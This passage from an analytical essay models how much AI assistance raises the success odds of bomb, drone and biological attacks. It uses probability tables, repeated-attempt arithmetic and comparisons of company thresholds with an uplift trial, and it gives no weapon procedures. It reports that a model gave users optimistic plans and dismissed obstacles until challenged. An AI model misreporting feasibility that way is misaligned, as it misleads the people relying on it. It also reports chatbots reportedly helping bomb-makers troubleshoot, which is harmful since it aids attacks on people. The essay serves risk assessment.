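| Instructions rise to 0.9 | 5.4% | 20% |
| Practice also rises to 0.3 | 8.1% | 30% |
| Supplies also rise to 0.51 | 13.8% | 30% |

By the last row, the uplift is 4.6 times in one column and 1.5 times in the other. Most real cases probably fall between the two. Armed groups with a sponsor or territory seem closer to the right-hand column, since they tend to get their inputs together. A lone attacker may be closer to the left, because finding a manual online has little to do with having a workshop or steady hands.

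Anterola and colleagues say that they neglect correlation between stages. Their formula is still exact if each probability applies only to people who have got through the earlier stages. In the extreme case above, 60 per cent of the groups with instructions also have supplies, and two-thirds of those have practice, which gives 20 per cent. But when AI changes who gets through the first stage, the later probabilities can change too. Once 90 groups have instructions, only a third of them have supplies. An analyst who raised the first probability to 0.9 and left the others unchanged would get 36 per cent and report an uplift of 1.8 times when there was none.

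### Help beyond instructions

The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether AI can improve practice and supplies at all. The specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 thought it was very strong at planning and logistics, and a chatbot can presumably help with ordinary purchasing too. Boko Haram's bomb-makers reportedly used chatbots to find faults as they worked.

But the testers also found that Mythos 5.1 gave users optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, and the others tended to carry them forward. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a weapon with the model, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers.

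The same model could raise an expert's chance of completing the practical work while leaving a novice's almost unchanged. It could even lower a novice's chance if bad advice about supplies used up the novice's money. Someone estimating uplift for novices therefore can't use the improvement in practical work measured in a test with experts.

### Trying again

A group that can make 20 independent attempts, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, has about a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰). If each attempt has a 5.4 per cent chance, that rises to about 67 per cent. The gap is 21 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a single attempt, but the ratio falls from 1.8 to about 1.5. Where every success does separate harm, as with roadside bombs, the expected number of successes is a better measure. It rises from 0.6 to about 1.1, so the ratio is still 1.8.

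Someone working alone rarely gets 20 tries. A failure may injure the attacker, use up the materials or alert the police. If each failure has a one in two chance of stopping the attacker, their chance of succeeding is about 6 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with it, however many attempts they plan. The Taliban could keep going after losing several bombs for each one that worked, but Faisal Shahzad had only one attempt in Times Square.

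A group that survives its failures can also learn from them. Suppose its practice starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.02 after each try. Its chance of at least one success in 20 tries is then about 70 per cent without any AI, slightly higher than the chance for a group that had better instructions but learned nothing. If AI halved the time each attempt took, a group could make 40 tries in the same period. At 3 per cent each, those tries would also give it about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success.

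Anthropic has begun to measure time saved. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders in a planning exercise on harmless topics estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. The teams had 16 hours, and no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The saving is large but applies only to planning. If an attempt takes 15 days of planning and 100 days of laboratory work, cutting the planning to two days shortens the whole attempt by about 11 per cent.

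Real attempts are not independent. A group with a faulty manual may fail for the same reason every time, and a group with no supplier will not find one just by trying again. An enemy's countermeasures can also defeat a whole series of attempts, as the jammers did in west Mosul. The table shows how the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts depends on what stays fixed between them.

| What stays fixed for each group | No AI | Better instructions | Ratio |
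|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 67% | 1.5 |
| Whether it can get supplies | 26% | 29% | 1.1 |
| Whether its instructions are sound | 35% | 64% | 1.8 |

If a group's access to supplies never changes between tries, 30 per cent of groups have supplies, and most of those eventually succeed even without AI. The other groups never succeed, so better instructions add very little. If the instructions never change, half the groups would repeat the same mistake forever without better ones, and correcting it helps as much over 20 tries as in one. A chatbot's help with finding faults would be especially valuable to these groups, but some of them would notice the mistake without it, which would bring their results closer to the first row.

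### From one attempt to a yearly risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. Its model uses six numbers: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

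Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1 per cent. Most of the newly capable people do not have doctorates in laboratory biology, and Righetti thinks they are much less likely to try than people who do. Even so, Righetti assumes that AI doubles the share of people with science degrees who try, an effect that no laboratory trial could measure.

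The 90 per cent range for the yearly risk with AI runs from 0.15 per cent to nearly 13 per cent, a factor of 85. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. They could see Righetti's reasoning, so their rough agreement is only a modest check. The model is more useful for identifying which assumptions people disagree about than for its final figure.

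*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a more general procedure. Experts estimate each part of the risk without AI, then estimate how each part would change if a model reached particular scores on particular tests. A computer simulation carries the uncertainty in these estimates through to the total. The baseline is likely to be the weak point. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that uncertain data, differences between settings and the role of tacit knowledge make uplift in biology hard to measure. If nobody would attempt an attack without AI, the baseline is zero and uplift can't be expressed as a ratio, but an analyst can still report the added risk.

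### Carrying the lesson to biological and chemical weapons

Drone builders can see at once whether a drone flies, but a biologist may wait days to find out that the cells have died. An attacker also can't test a biological weapon on people without risking both infection and detection. Slow feedback and few safe trials should make practice scarcer than it was for insurgents. If practice in the earlier example were 0.05 rather than 0.2, better instructions would raise success from 0.75 to 1.35 per cent. The ratio would still be 1.8, but the gain would be only 0.6 percentage points.

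But the same conditions could make good advice worth more. A builder who can test every day will soon discover much of what a chatbot would have said. In the flat loaf example, good advice saved the baker a day and a half of testing, and it would save about six weeks for someone who could run only one test a month.

Good instructions may also last longer for biology than for drones, because jamming can make drone advice obsolete within weeks, while an enemy can't change how cells grow. Governments can tighten controls on what people buy, but that affects supplies more than the written procedure.

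Brent and McKelvey rely on this kind of transfer when they use Breivik's bomb to argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier to biological weapons than many experts think. The comparison is strongest for an attacker who, like Breivik, has years to prepare and a legal source of materials. Knoll's finding about complex bombs in Iraq supports the opposite conclusion, though less clearly because Iran controlled the parts.

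Anthropic's risk report concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development far more than that of nuclear and radiological weapons, which are limited by access to materials. This seems right for nuclear weapons but is less certain for biological ones. Anthropic accepts that experts disagree about tacit knowledge and that it is hard to infer from test scores how much a model would help with a project lasting months.

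The harm from one success is different too. A roadside bomb that works may kill a few people, so an insurgent army needs many successes. A contagious disease could spread from a single success, so even a very small chance per attempt matters if enough people try. Chemical weapons are more like bombs. Anthropic thinks attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, and each would give the police another chance to find them.

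For these reasons, a success rate from Iraq or Ukraine does not predict the success rate of a biological attack. The tendency of inputs to arrive together is more likely to hold for biological attacks, since a working laboratory usually has equipment, trained staff and written procedures in the same building.

### What an estimate should report

An uplift figure is hard to interpret without five pieces of information.

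- The user: what training they have, and whether they work alone or in a group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms but more in absolute ones. A rise from 60 to 66 per cent is a ratio of only 1.1, yet it adds more successes per hundred attempts than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.
- The baseline: which tools the comparison group had, and from what year.
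- The stage measured: the same review recommends separate results for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure.
- The supplies assumed: whether participants had to find and pay for materials and equipment, or found them on the shelf.
- The attempts allowed: how many tries people had, how long they had to make them, and what a failure cost.

Existing thresholds and trials differ a lot on these points. The table compares the wording of two company thresholds with the design of Active Site's trial.

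| | Anthropic's CB-1 | OpenAI's High | Active Site's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Novices working alone, mostly undergraduates |
| Baseline | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | The internet in 2025, without AI |
| Stage | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Creating a known threat | Five laboratory tasks |
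| Supplies | Not stated | Not stated | A fully equipped laboratory |
| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated | Unlimited for eight weeks |

Even a large, clear effect in such a trial would not show that a model had crossed either threshold for someone who had to equip a laboratory in secret and could fail only once. Researchers could better approximate those conditions by limiting some participants to one or two attempts, or by giving them a budget and having them choose and order harmless materials themselves. Comparing their results with those of participants in a stocked laboratory would give a direct estimate of how much supplies and repeated attempts matter.
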